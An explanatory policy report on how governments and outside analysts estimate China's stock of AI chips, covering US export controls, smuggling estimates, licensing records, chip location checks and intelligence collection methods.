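# What governments and outside analysts can each see of a foreign country's AI computing stock

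## What is a foreign compute stock, and who tries to count it?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best known are the American company Nvidia's data-centre chips: the A100, the faster H100 and H200, the newer B200, and the H20, a slower chip developed for China to comply with US rules. A country's compute stock is the total AI computing capacity it holds at a given date. Rival governments want to know its size because it limits how large a model the country can train and how widely it can use AI models. Outside researchers want the same figure, partly to judge whether export controls work. Most of them, like most governments, focus on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports and investigates violations, has restricted sales of advanced chips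 to China since October 2022. Some of China's supply has since come through smugglers and front companies.

Nobody observes the stock directly. Sales, licences and factory output are all flows, amounts per quarter or per year, and an analyst has to add them up:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + lawful imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − chips retired or shipped out

An error in one year therefore carries into later years. An analyst who misses 50,000 chips in 2024 is still missing them in 2026, unless the chips have worn out by then.

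### Putting different chips on one scale

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little. Analysts therefore usually convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, measures that speed in *Diversion and resale* (2026) in dense 8-bit operations per second. These are calculations on short, low-precision numbers, and "dense" means the measure gives no credit for shortcuts that skip zeros. Its table of smuggling cases lists 400 A100s as 126 H100e, or 0.315 each, and a batch of 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, as about 111,000 H100e. If the other 10,000 chips count as one H100e each, each B200 counts as roughly 2.5.

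With those rates, an invented data centre of 800 chips works out as follows.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 0.315 | 126 |
| H100 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| B200 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | | 676 |

Identifying the chip model can matter as much as counting the chips correctly. The B200s are an eighth of the chips but 37% of the capacity. Someone who knew only that the building held 800 chips could estimate its capacity at anywhere from 252 H100e, if all were A100s, to 2,000, if all were B200s.

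H100e measures only arithmetic speed. A chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, and for some work those speeds limit performance. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, so it adds little to a total in H100e. But when the US government restricted it in April 2025, it also required licences for any circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them, as Nvidia (2025) told investors. H100e probably understates how useful a stock with many H20s is, at least for running existing models.

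### Four ways to gain computing power

A country under export controls can import chips lawfully, make its own, smuggle them in, or rent machines that stand somewhere else.

Lawful imports have been large. Epoch AI estimates that China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, or around 220,000 H100e, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025. But an approved sale does not always lead to an import. In May 2026, BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had still not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its August outlook. It made the same assumption in November, according to the summary of its filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).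 These outlooks are cautious forecasts and don't prove that sales were zero, but counting every approved licence as an import would overstate the stock.

Domestic production means chips from Chinese designers, above all Huawei's Ascend series. Foreign observers have no American sales records for these chips, so they have to estimate production from factory capacity, yields and whatever the companies announce.

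Smuggling usually starts with diversion, the redirection of a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. The chip then has to enter China and reach a user. A chip can be diverted without reaching China. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a pass-through company, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. The hardest unknown is the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that investigators or reporters have noticed. If known cases add up to 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 50% would mean 200,000 in all, and a rate of 10% would mean a million. Estimators therefore publish a 90% interval, a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Epoch AI's interval for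 chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

Renting chips abroad gives a country's companies more computing power but doesn't add to the country's stock. When a company in Shenzhen trains a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips count towards Malaysia's stock, and their owner can cut the company off. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling figures. US rules generally allowed these rentals when Epoch published the figures in April 2026. Rented chips may still matter as much as owned ones for what Chinese companies can train this year.

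Two careful totals for China's compute stock can differ solely because one counts hardware by location and the other by ownership. A data centre in Singapore or Malaysia that a Chinese company's subsidiary owns outright is part of China's stock by ownership but not by location. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate goes by location, since it covers only hardware physically moved into China, while US licensing requirements depend on both location and the buyer's headquarters.

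### The US controls since 2022

Before October 2022 the US controlled chipmaking machinery and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei. On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first rule on advanced chips as a class. It tightened and widened that rule a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to sell these chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer was located.

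On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 chip to China now required a licence, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Demand for the H20 fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Washington lifted the restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports.

President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China. BIS put the change into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial for such applications with case-by-case review. One condition is somewhat useful to anyone counting chips, because it caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what US customers have received for use in the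 United States.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also moved the headquarters requirement to a different section of the regulations. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, it became unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did, and that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed a licence. Officials disagreed over whether there had been a gap in the controls, according to a second-hand account of a Bloomberg report in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The possible gap matters for counting because any chips that exporters sold in the belief that no licence was necessary would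 have left no licence file, and the sales would not look like smuggling either.

The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers rented computing. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. An exception for US-owned buyers carries reporting duties. BIS issued the rule,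 but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million points of total processing performance, at one site or across linked sites. That score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already supplied more than this to Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

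These changes moved the boundary between lawful imports and smuggling several times. For example, an H20 could lawfully be shipped to Shanghai without a licence in March 2025, but not in May. To separate lawful imports from smuggled chips, an analyst needs to know when each chip arrived as well as its model.

### The counters

In government, the work starts at BIS, which receives the licence applications. Its export control officers abroad carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to confirm that controlled goods are in the declared place and put to the declared use. BIS agents also investigate suspected violations, often alongside the FBI, and the Justice Department prosecutes the criminal cases. Licences and cases each show these bodies only part of the flow of goods. The intelligence agencies can try to estimate the whole, using intercepted messages, human sources and satellites.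 Their estimates are classified, so only people with a security clearance may read them.

No such estimate of China's stock has been published, as far as anyone outside government can tell. The official view becomes public through testimony, court papers, joint statements and leaks. The official record on the controls is firm, since the rules and guidance are public. The record on smuggling consists largely of indictments, and prosecutors have yet to prove many of those allegations in court.

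Outsiders do open-source analysis, which is research that uses only lawfully available material such as court papers, trade records, satellite pictures and press reports. The main public estimates of smuggled chips come from Epoch AI, from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and from Aqib Zakaria at the publication ChinaTalk. These estimates are partly dependent on one another, because Zakaria started from the think tank's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled part of its method on the same work. All of them rely on journalists, who have interviewed chip dealers in China and traced individual shipments. Epoch AI also relies on cases brought by American prosecutors, so the outside estimates would get worse if those cases stopped.

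Companies may know more about particular shipments than governments or outside analysts do. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, and it has sent staff to inspect large installations. Its published figures are much coarser. They group revenue by billing address, which is poor evidence of whether a chip is or isn't in a given country. Fortune (2025) reported in August that customers with a billing address in China accounted for $2.8 billion of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and customers invoiced in Singapore for $10.1 billion. Nvidia said that products billed to Singapore almost always ship elsewhere, and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there, so the Singapore figure should not be read as a measure of chips going on to China.

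### Public, restricted and classified

Much of what officials know and researchers don't is restricted government data, which means records, such as licence files, that are not classified but that the law keeps from the public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release would serve the national interest. The reason is mostly commercial, since competitors could learn from an application who is buying what.

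The January 2026 rule shows some of what such a file can hold. An exporter that wants to sell H200s to China must report how many units it has shipped to customers in the United States, describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China or six other named countries. The list of remote users would be very useful to someone trying to work out who uses China's computing power. Collecting this information requires no spying, and government staff could read it without a security clearance.

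Even a single document can contain both public and restricted information. When BIS invited comments on its November 2026 rule, it told companies with confidential business information to file two versions, one with the sensitive pages marked and one for publication.

Other information is classified because disclosing it could damage national security, often by exposing how an agency learned it. BIS could in principle publish totals from its licence files, by chip model and quarter, without naming a buyer, but an intelligence agency may be unable to release even a rounded number if a rival could use it to identify the source.

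One order of H200s can leave public, restricted and classified traces. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which includes the order, is public. The export license application, which names the buyer and the building, is restricted. An intercepted call in which the buyer offers half the servers to someone else would be classified, at least until a prosecutor used it in court.

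## What can export-control agencies see that outsiders cannot?

US agencies learn where chips go mostly from paperwork that companies must file when they sell and ship them. Suppose that in January 2027 a server maker in California sells 100 servers, each with eight B200s, to a Malaysian-owned data-centre company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The order comes to about 2,000 H100e, and the US government receives records on each server.

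The laws that entitle officials to these records are public, so the extent of their powers is well established. There is much less public evidence on how well officials use those powers, and most of it comes from their own testimony to Congress.

### From sale to installation

The seller starts by applying to BIS for a licence, which sales to Malaysia have required since November 2026. The application lists the chips, their number and value, the companies that will handle them on the way, the final user and the purpose. BIS passes it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy for review. If BIS grants the licence, officials know how many chips the seller is allowed to send to Johor, but not yet how many it will send.

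When the servers leave California, the seller or its freight company files an export declaration listing the product code, quantity, value, licence number, carrier, and the recipient's name and address. The Census Bureau turns these declarations into monthly trade statistics, so anyone can look up the value of the computers that went to Malaysia in a given month. But the product codes group AI servers with other machines, and the published figures don't name buyers.

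US Customs and Border Protection has the carrier's manifest, which lists the cargo, and whatever its officers find if they open a crate. Outsiders can buy data from ship manifests, parts of which US law makes public, from commercial firms. But expensive servers usually travel by air, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the agency doesn't have to release aircraft manifests. Malaysian customs officers record the shipment's arrival, but US officials can only request that record.

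The companies hold the fullest records. BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, requires the parties to a sale to keep their contracts, invoices and correspondence for five years. BIS can inspect or subpoena these records, and in a criminal case a grand jury can subpoena them too. BIS may learn from an email that the buyer always meant to resell the servers, which no one would disclose on a licence application. These powers are much weaker against a Malaysian company with no American office, so BIS relies mostly on the threat of cutting such a company off from US goods.

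If the seller finds out in March that its customer has a hidden Chinese parent, it can report itself to BIS and hope for a lower penalty. BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that this was too little to deter violators. It is probably also too little to get some of them to report themselves. His complaint is stronger for small shipments, since the fine for an illegal $40 million order could already reach $80 million.

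The payment can leave a record too. Banks in the United States have to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, about transactions they suspect involve crime. A bank might notice, for example, that a company founded last month is paying millions for servers with money from an unrelated firm in Hong Kong. FinCEN and BIS have asked banks to put a keyword in reports about suspected export-control evasion so analysts can find them. A payment that does not go through a bank in the United States produces no such report.

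The table gives the legal basis of each record and who can read it. Its last row covers visits to the buyer.

| Record | Legal basis | Who in government can read it | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Export Control Reform Act; Export Administration Regulations | BIS; Defense, State and Energy; committees of Congress on request | Totals; whatever the applicant chooses to reveal |
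| Export declaration | Title 13 of the US Code; Foreign Trade Regulations | Census Bureau, customs, BIS | Monthly statistics by product code and country |
| Customs data | Title 19 of the US Code | Customs; investigators at BIS and other agencies | Parts of ship manifests, but not aircraft manifests |
| Company records | Export Control Reform Act; grand jury subpoenas | BIS agents, prosecutors | Extracts in indictments and settlements |
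| Voluntary disclosure | Export Administration Regulations | BIS; the Justice Department in criminal cases | Usually nothing, unless BIS publishes a penalty or the company tells investors |
| Suspicious-activity report | Bank Secrecy Act | FinCEN; BIS, the FBI and other agencies with access | Nothing; a bank may not even reveal that it filed one |
| End-use check | Export Control Reform Act | BIS and embassy staff | Yearly totals; the names of some companies that BIS could not verify |

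### The confidentiality rule

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act makes confidential the information that BIS obtains through licensing, reporting duties or enforcement, including companies' requests for advice and the evidence in investigations. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts information that another law, such as section 1761(h), keeps secret. BIS would therefore normally refuse a researcher's request for the Johor licence.

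Congress has more access. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can ask for licence files, and BIS has to supply them. The committee can publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved about $61 billion worth of licences for Huawei's suppliers in roughly six months. Suppliers rarely ship everything they are licensed to ship, so this figure was an upper limit on Huawei's licensed purchases.

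Section 1761(h) doesn't stop companies from discussing their own licences, as Nvidia did with its investors over the H20. Outsiders also learn from penalties and prosecutions. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company. But such cases are a poor sample of the trade, because they include only illegal sales that somebody noticed.

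### How an end-use check works

BIS can also have a US official visit the buyer, either before it decides on the licence, to find out whether the company exists and could plausibly use the chips, or after delivery, to find out whether the servers are there. The official, who may be an export control officer, arranges a date with the buyer, and often with the host government, and gets the serial numbers from the shipping papers. During the visit, the official compares the machines with those papers, asks who uses them and for what, and then reports whether the buyer's account matches what they found.

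In China these checks depend on the government's consent. Under a 2004 understanding, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce arranges them and its officials attend. BIS announced in October 2022 that it would put a company on its Unverified List, which makes buying US goods harder, if the host government held up a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. Both lists are public, so outsiders sometimes learn that BIS couldn't complete a check, but they don't normally learn which companies passed.

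Checking a random sample of machines is a good way to detect large shortfalls. If 10 of the 100 servers in Johor were missing, an official who looked for 20 serial numbers chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of noticing. If only one were missing, the chance would be 20%. The check covers only one site on one day. A buyer who knows the date can borrow the servers back for the visit, or wait until the official has left before shipping them on.

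Companies that diverted chips have deceived inspectors. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. That seems right, but BIS would struggle to do this abroad because it usually needs the host country's cooperation and has few officers for the work.

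### What the records miss

The servers from California are an easy case because they cross a US border. Much of Nvidia's hardware never does, because its main chipmaker, TSMC, is in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers build many of the servers there and elsewhere outside the United States. US controls still apply to this hardware through the foreign direct product rule, which extends licensing to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. But exporters file US export declarations only for goods that leave the United States, so a server that flies from Taipei to Johor can need an American licence and still be missing from American export data. BIS knows what it approved, but it needs reports from the seller or help from Taiwan or Malaysia to learn what arrived.

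Before November 2026, a seller did not need a licence to supply a Malaysian company that had no parent in China or another restricted country. A server built in Taiwan could therefore reach Johor without BIS having a licence file or an export declaration for it.

Lawful H200 sales to China are probably easier for officials to count. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets a condition that every shipment must meet "prior to export from the United States". The chips therefore pass through US territory, which gives officials an export declaration as well as a licence. Officials may know the lawful flow into China quite precisely but know much less about chips in Southeast Asia, some of which could be diverted to China.

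Once servers are abroad, the US government learns of a resale only if someone reports it or an investigator finds it. The Johor company would need a new licence to sell them to a Chinese-owned firm next door, but it won't apply for one if it means to break the law. The servers wouldn't have to cross a border, so customs officers might never see them. According to Peters, BIS fined the engineering company Exyte $1.5 million for failing to prevent such transfers within a country to blacklisted firms. If the servers leave Malaysia, customs there may have a record. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but a smuggler can describe the cargo as something else.

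Records can also all be accurate and still mislead officials when a sale passes through a chain of companies. The California seller can honestly name the Johor company as the final user. The bank sees an ordinary payment, and the official who visits in April finds all 100 servers. None of them sees the contract under which a second company takes the machines in May. Peters testified that violators use "increasingly complex international networks" to hide what they do, and that the growing number of cases outpaces BIS's resources. He was asking Congress for money, which gave him a reason to stress the difficulty, but the pass-through company in the Supermicro indictment fits his description.

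Export records are even less useful for tracking Huawei's chips, because no American company sold them. The records also don't show when a Chinese data centre scraps its old A100s, because nobody has to report that to BIS.

### What the November 2026 rule adds

The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives BIS information it did not have before. For Malaysia and the four other countries the rule singles out, BIS should now get a record of advanced-chip sales wherever the chips are made. The record will be a licence application or, if the buyer is US-owned, a report from the seller.

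Licences for data centres with Chinese customers will also produce records of who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what it knows, but the regulations treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

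The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre in Japan buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume of computing to a company from Shenzhen, the data centre's owner or operator has to apply. Morrison Foerster point out that this holds even if the owner or operator wasn't a party to the original sale. The applications could give officials a fairly good list of the larger foreign data centres that openly serve Chinese companies.

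BIS does not see smaller rentals. It adds several sites together for the threshold of about 760 H100e only if they are linked, meaning that they share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. An operator with four unlinked sites outside the five listed countries could rent 700 H100e at each to Chinese customers, for a total of 2,800 H100e, almost four times the threshold, without needing a remote-access licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together before comments close on 19 January 2027.

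Part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise by one of several permitted routes. The rule removes some of those routes for designers based in countries where AI chip exports need a licence. BIS should now receive more of these orders as licence applications, which would let it see some of the Chinese chip supply that doesn't come from American sellers.

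BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions and tighter licensing. That may persuade some governments to share customs records. But Morrison Foerster finds that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely, and data-centre operators that fear penalties for those deployments have less reason to volunteer information about them.

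All this depends on people filing honestly. A smuggler who lied to the seller before November can now lie on a licence application, though the lie gives investigators a document to check and another offence to charge. Outsiders gain very little because the new applications and reports fall under the same confidentiality rule, so the gap between what BIS knows and what researchers know will probably widen.

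### Locating a chip by signal delay

A licence file records a chip's intended destination, which may differ from its actual location. The method under discussion for checking that location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A computer in a known place, say Singapore, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, which shows which chip answered and that nobody recorded the reply in advance. The computer in Singapore measures how long this took. The signal has to travel out and back, so

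greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a reply after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 450 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and someone who had smuggled the chip there could only make it slower.

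A slow reply says little about a chip's location, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Johor with a bad connection might answer after 40 milliseconds, which is consistent with any place within 4,000 kilometres, including southern China. The checker therefore needs computers close to the permitted data centres, and using several of them can narrow the area further. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one building in Johor from another, or even to reliably tell Johor from Singapore.

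A fast, correctly signed reply would prove that the chip's key was near Singapore at that moment. If someone had extracted the key, a small device in Singapore could send the reply while the chip itself was in Shenzhen. The check also does not identify the user, so a chip in Johor passes even if a company in Shenzhen rents it all year.

For counting a compute stock, the most useful result might be the number of chips that do not respond to location checks. Suppose companies ship 500,000 chips with this function abroad in a year, and 480,000 of them later respond from permitted places. If nobody has faked a response, at most 20,000 have been diverted, and some of those will be broken or offline. Estimates of smuggling now depend on a guess at the detection rate, but for these chips officials would have a measured upper limit.

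Fleet Intelligence, a tool of this type that Nvidia introduced in 2025, uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The tool's records feed BIS audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

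The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is still a small share. Even at an assumed $50,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $5 billion, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. The requirement also leaves out buyers that aren't neoclouds, and a company that buys servers to smuggle them is unlikely to run the software. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

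### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of checking compulsory. The bill would require tracking chips through facility inspections, company attestations of where the chips are, or signals exchanged with the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman reads the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 as requiring only one of these methods, chosen by the Commerce Department. On that reading, the department could comply by ordering periodic audits, which have the same weaknesses as today's end-use checks.

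The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, Newsroom America reported. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in all cases. But so far it has run on the machines of customers with little reason to cheat, and nobody has shown publicly how well it would work against a smuggler with good engineers.

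Nvidia's public objection in 2025 was mainly about security. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would give hackers and hostile states a way in. A location check needs neither, but any function that the owner can't remove gives attackers something more to probe. Such a function may also deter buyers. Days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20.

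Resellers worry more about delay. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed screening. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped those customers get chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

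In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the package needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the text within days (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act was still not law on 4 December. Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, so more legislators would probably see those licences.

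The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline and the president signs it this month, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027. The requirement would cover chips exported or transferred from then on, so it would not help anyone find chips smuggled into China before then.

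## What can intelligence services add?

Licence files and location checks are little help in finding chips that smugglers have already brought into China. To find those, the US government depends on its intelligence agencies, which can look for undeclared hardware. The agencies have published almost nothing about how they look for AI chips, so outsiders have to infer their reach from what each collection method can do in general. The little official evidence about the chips themselves comes mostly from two statements that unnamed officials gave Reuters about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and from the agencies' annual unclassified threat assessments.

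### Intercepts, informants and allies

Suppose that a company in Gansu, a province in north-west China, runs a hall with 4,000 smuggled B200s, or about 10,000 H100e.

Signals intelligence is the collection of calls, messages and computer data, either by intercepting them in transit or by breaking into a network. An agency that read the smuggler's messages could learn the buyer's name, the chip model, the number ordered and the delivery address. Breaking into the hall's network would be better, because the software that assigns work to the chips keeps a list of every chip and its user. The agency could then count the hall's chips almost exactly and get a good idea of what its customers were doing. Breaking into a military cluster with no outside connection would be much harder, and nobody outside government knows how often break-ins succeed elsewhere.

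The private Israeli security firm Lava has done something similar on a small scale. It identified 32 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, on the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (October 2026). Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. Nvidia responded that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". Thirty-two chips would fill only four servers, so the find doesn't show whether Nvidia is right.

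Messages about deals are poor evidence of how many chips a country has. Brokers advertise chips they don't have, and orders fall through. If three brokers in turn discuss selling the same 4,000 chips, an analyst who doesn't realize they are the same chips will count 12,000.

Human sources are probably most useful on ownership and purpose. An accountant at the Gansu hall might know that the company on the lease is a front, or that an army institute rents a third of the machines. But the accountant would know the size of only this hall and would have heard no more than rumours about others. Informants who sell information also have a reason to exaggerate. Keeping informants in China is hard too. Chinese security services broke up much of the CIA's network there between 2010 and 2012, according to former American officials. Even close attention to one person can leave basic questions unanswered.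 Alice Huang helped run Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. US intelligence officials told congressional aides in November 2026 that they still did not fully understand her role, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026).

Allied governments can share customs declarations, factory shipping records and company registers. If the Gansu servers passed through Johor, a Malaysian official might find the export papers, including the date and number of crates. Those papers would be good evidence of how many machines left Johor, but not of where they are now.

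An allied service that supplies a report normally decides who else may read it, so American officials may be unable to publish a figure from it. Two allies may also have heard the same story from the same broker, which makes one source look like two. And a government that has attracted billions of dollars in data-centre investment may be reluctant to find out that some of the chips are gone.

### What a satellite picture shows

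Government satellites take sharper pictures than the ones outsiders can buy. The physical limit depends mainly on the size of the mirror and its distance from the target:

smallest visible detail ≈ 1.22 × wavelength of light × distance ÷ mirror diameter

WorldView-3, a commercial satellite, has a mirror 1.1 metres wide and orbits at about 617 kilometres. For light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, the formula gives a resolution of 34 centimetres, close to the 31 centimetres its operator advertises. The largest American spy satellites probably have mirrors of about 2.4 metres. From a height of 250 kilometres, such a mirror could pick out details of around 6 centimetres. In 2019 President Trump posted a picture of a failed Iranian rocket launch, apparently from one of these satellites, and outside analysts judged the picture's resolution to be 10 centimetres or better.

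Satellite images sharper than commercial ones are very useful for studying missiles on a launch pad, but less useful for studying chips, which are hidden under a roof. Commercial images already show the building, the substation, the power lines and the rows of cooling units outside. A sharper image might also show the exact model of the cooling units, and so how much heat they can remove.

The US government's advantages in timing and infrared imaging may be more important. It can photograph the same site repeatedly, including at the hour when an informant expects a delivery. Its infrared sensors can show which cooling units are running, and therefore whether the hall is in use. Commercial infrared images are coarser. The government also buys commercial imagery, so its analysts can see almost everything that outsiders see. Outsiders, however, can publish their pictures and let others check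 the interpretation.

To get from a picture to a number of chips, an analyst first estimates the power supply, either from the transformers or by counting the cooling units and subtracting the spares. Then:

number of chips ≈ power supply ÷ power used per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment

The table does this for a hypothetical 100-megawatt building, using approximate values for each chip. The Ascend 910C, a Huawei chip, counts as about 0.75 H100e.

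| Chips inside | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.75 kW | 57,000 | 43,000 |
| H100 | 1.5 kW | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| B200 | 2 kW | 50,000 | 125,000 |

The same building could therefore hold 43,000 or 125,000 H100e if it is full of AI chips, but it could also be half empty or contain only ordinary web servers. Some of Nvidia's newest racks need liquid cooling, which changes the equipment outside, but other makers' servers use it too. A picture is most useful for setting an upper limit on what one site can run. It shows almost nothing about who owns the machines, so an analyst needs company records, an intercept or an informant to find that out.

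### Why the total is harder than the sighting

An agency needs only one good source to establish that a company has banned chips, but to establish how many chips China has, it needs to know about every large site, including those that nobody has thought to watch. Excellent reports on ten data centres give a minimum. To turn that minimum into a total, the agency needs a detection rate, and more secret information about the same ten sites doesn't help to estimate that rate.

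Statisticians can estimate how much a search has missed by comparing it with a second, independent search. Suppose an agency finds 40 data centres with smuggled chips through intercepts and 50 through satellites and informants, with 20 on both lists. Through intercepts, it found 20 of the 50 sites on the second list, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all sites that way, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100.

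Intelligence searches are rarely independent, though. An agency that hears about a data centre in a phone call will point a satellite at it. If this raises the overlap from 20 sites to 32, the same calculation gives about 63 sites, even though there are still 100. Cooperation between collectors makes each report more reliable, but it also makes the estimate of the total too low unless analysts correct for it.

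Agencies also choose targets by importance, so they will look at DeepSeek and the Chinese military before a provincial university with 64 H100s. This is sensible, but it makes the sites they know about unrepresentative of the rest. Chips look alike and are easy to move, so an analyst who hears of 1,000 H100s in Shenzhen in March and 1,000 in Gansu in June may not know whether they are the same chips.

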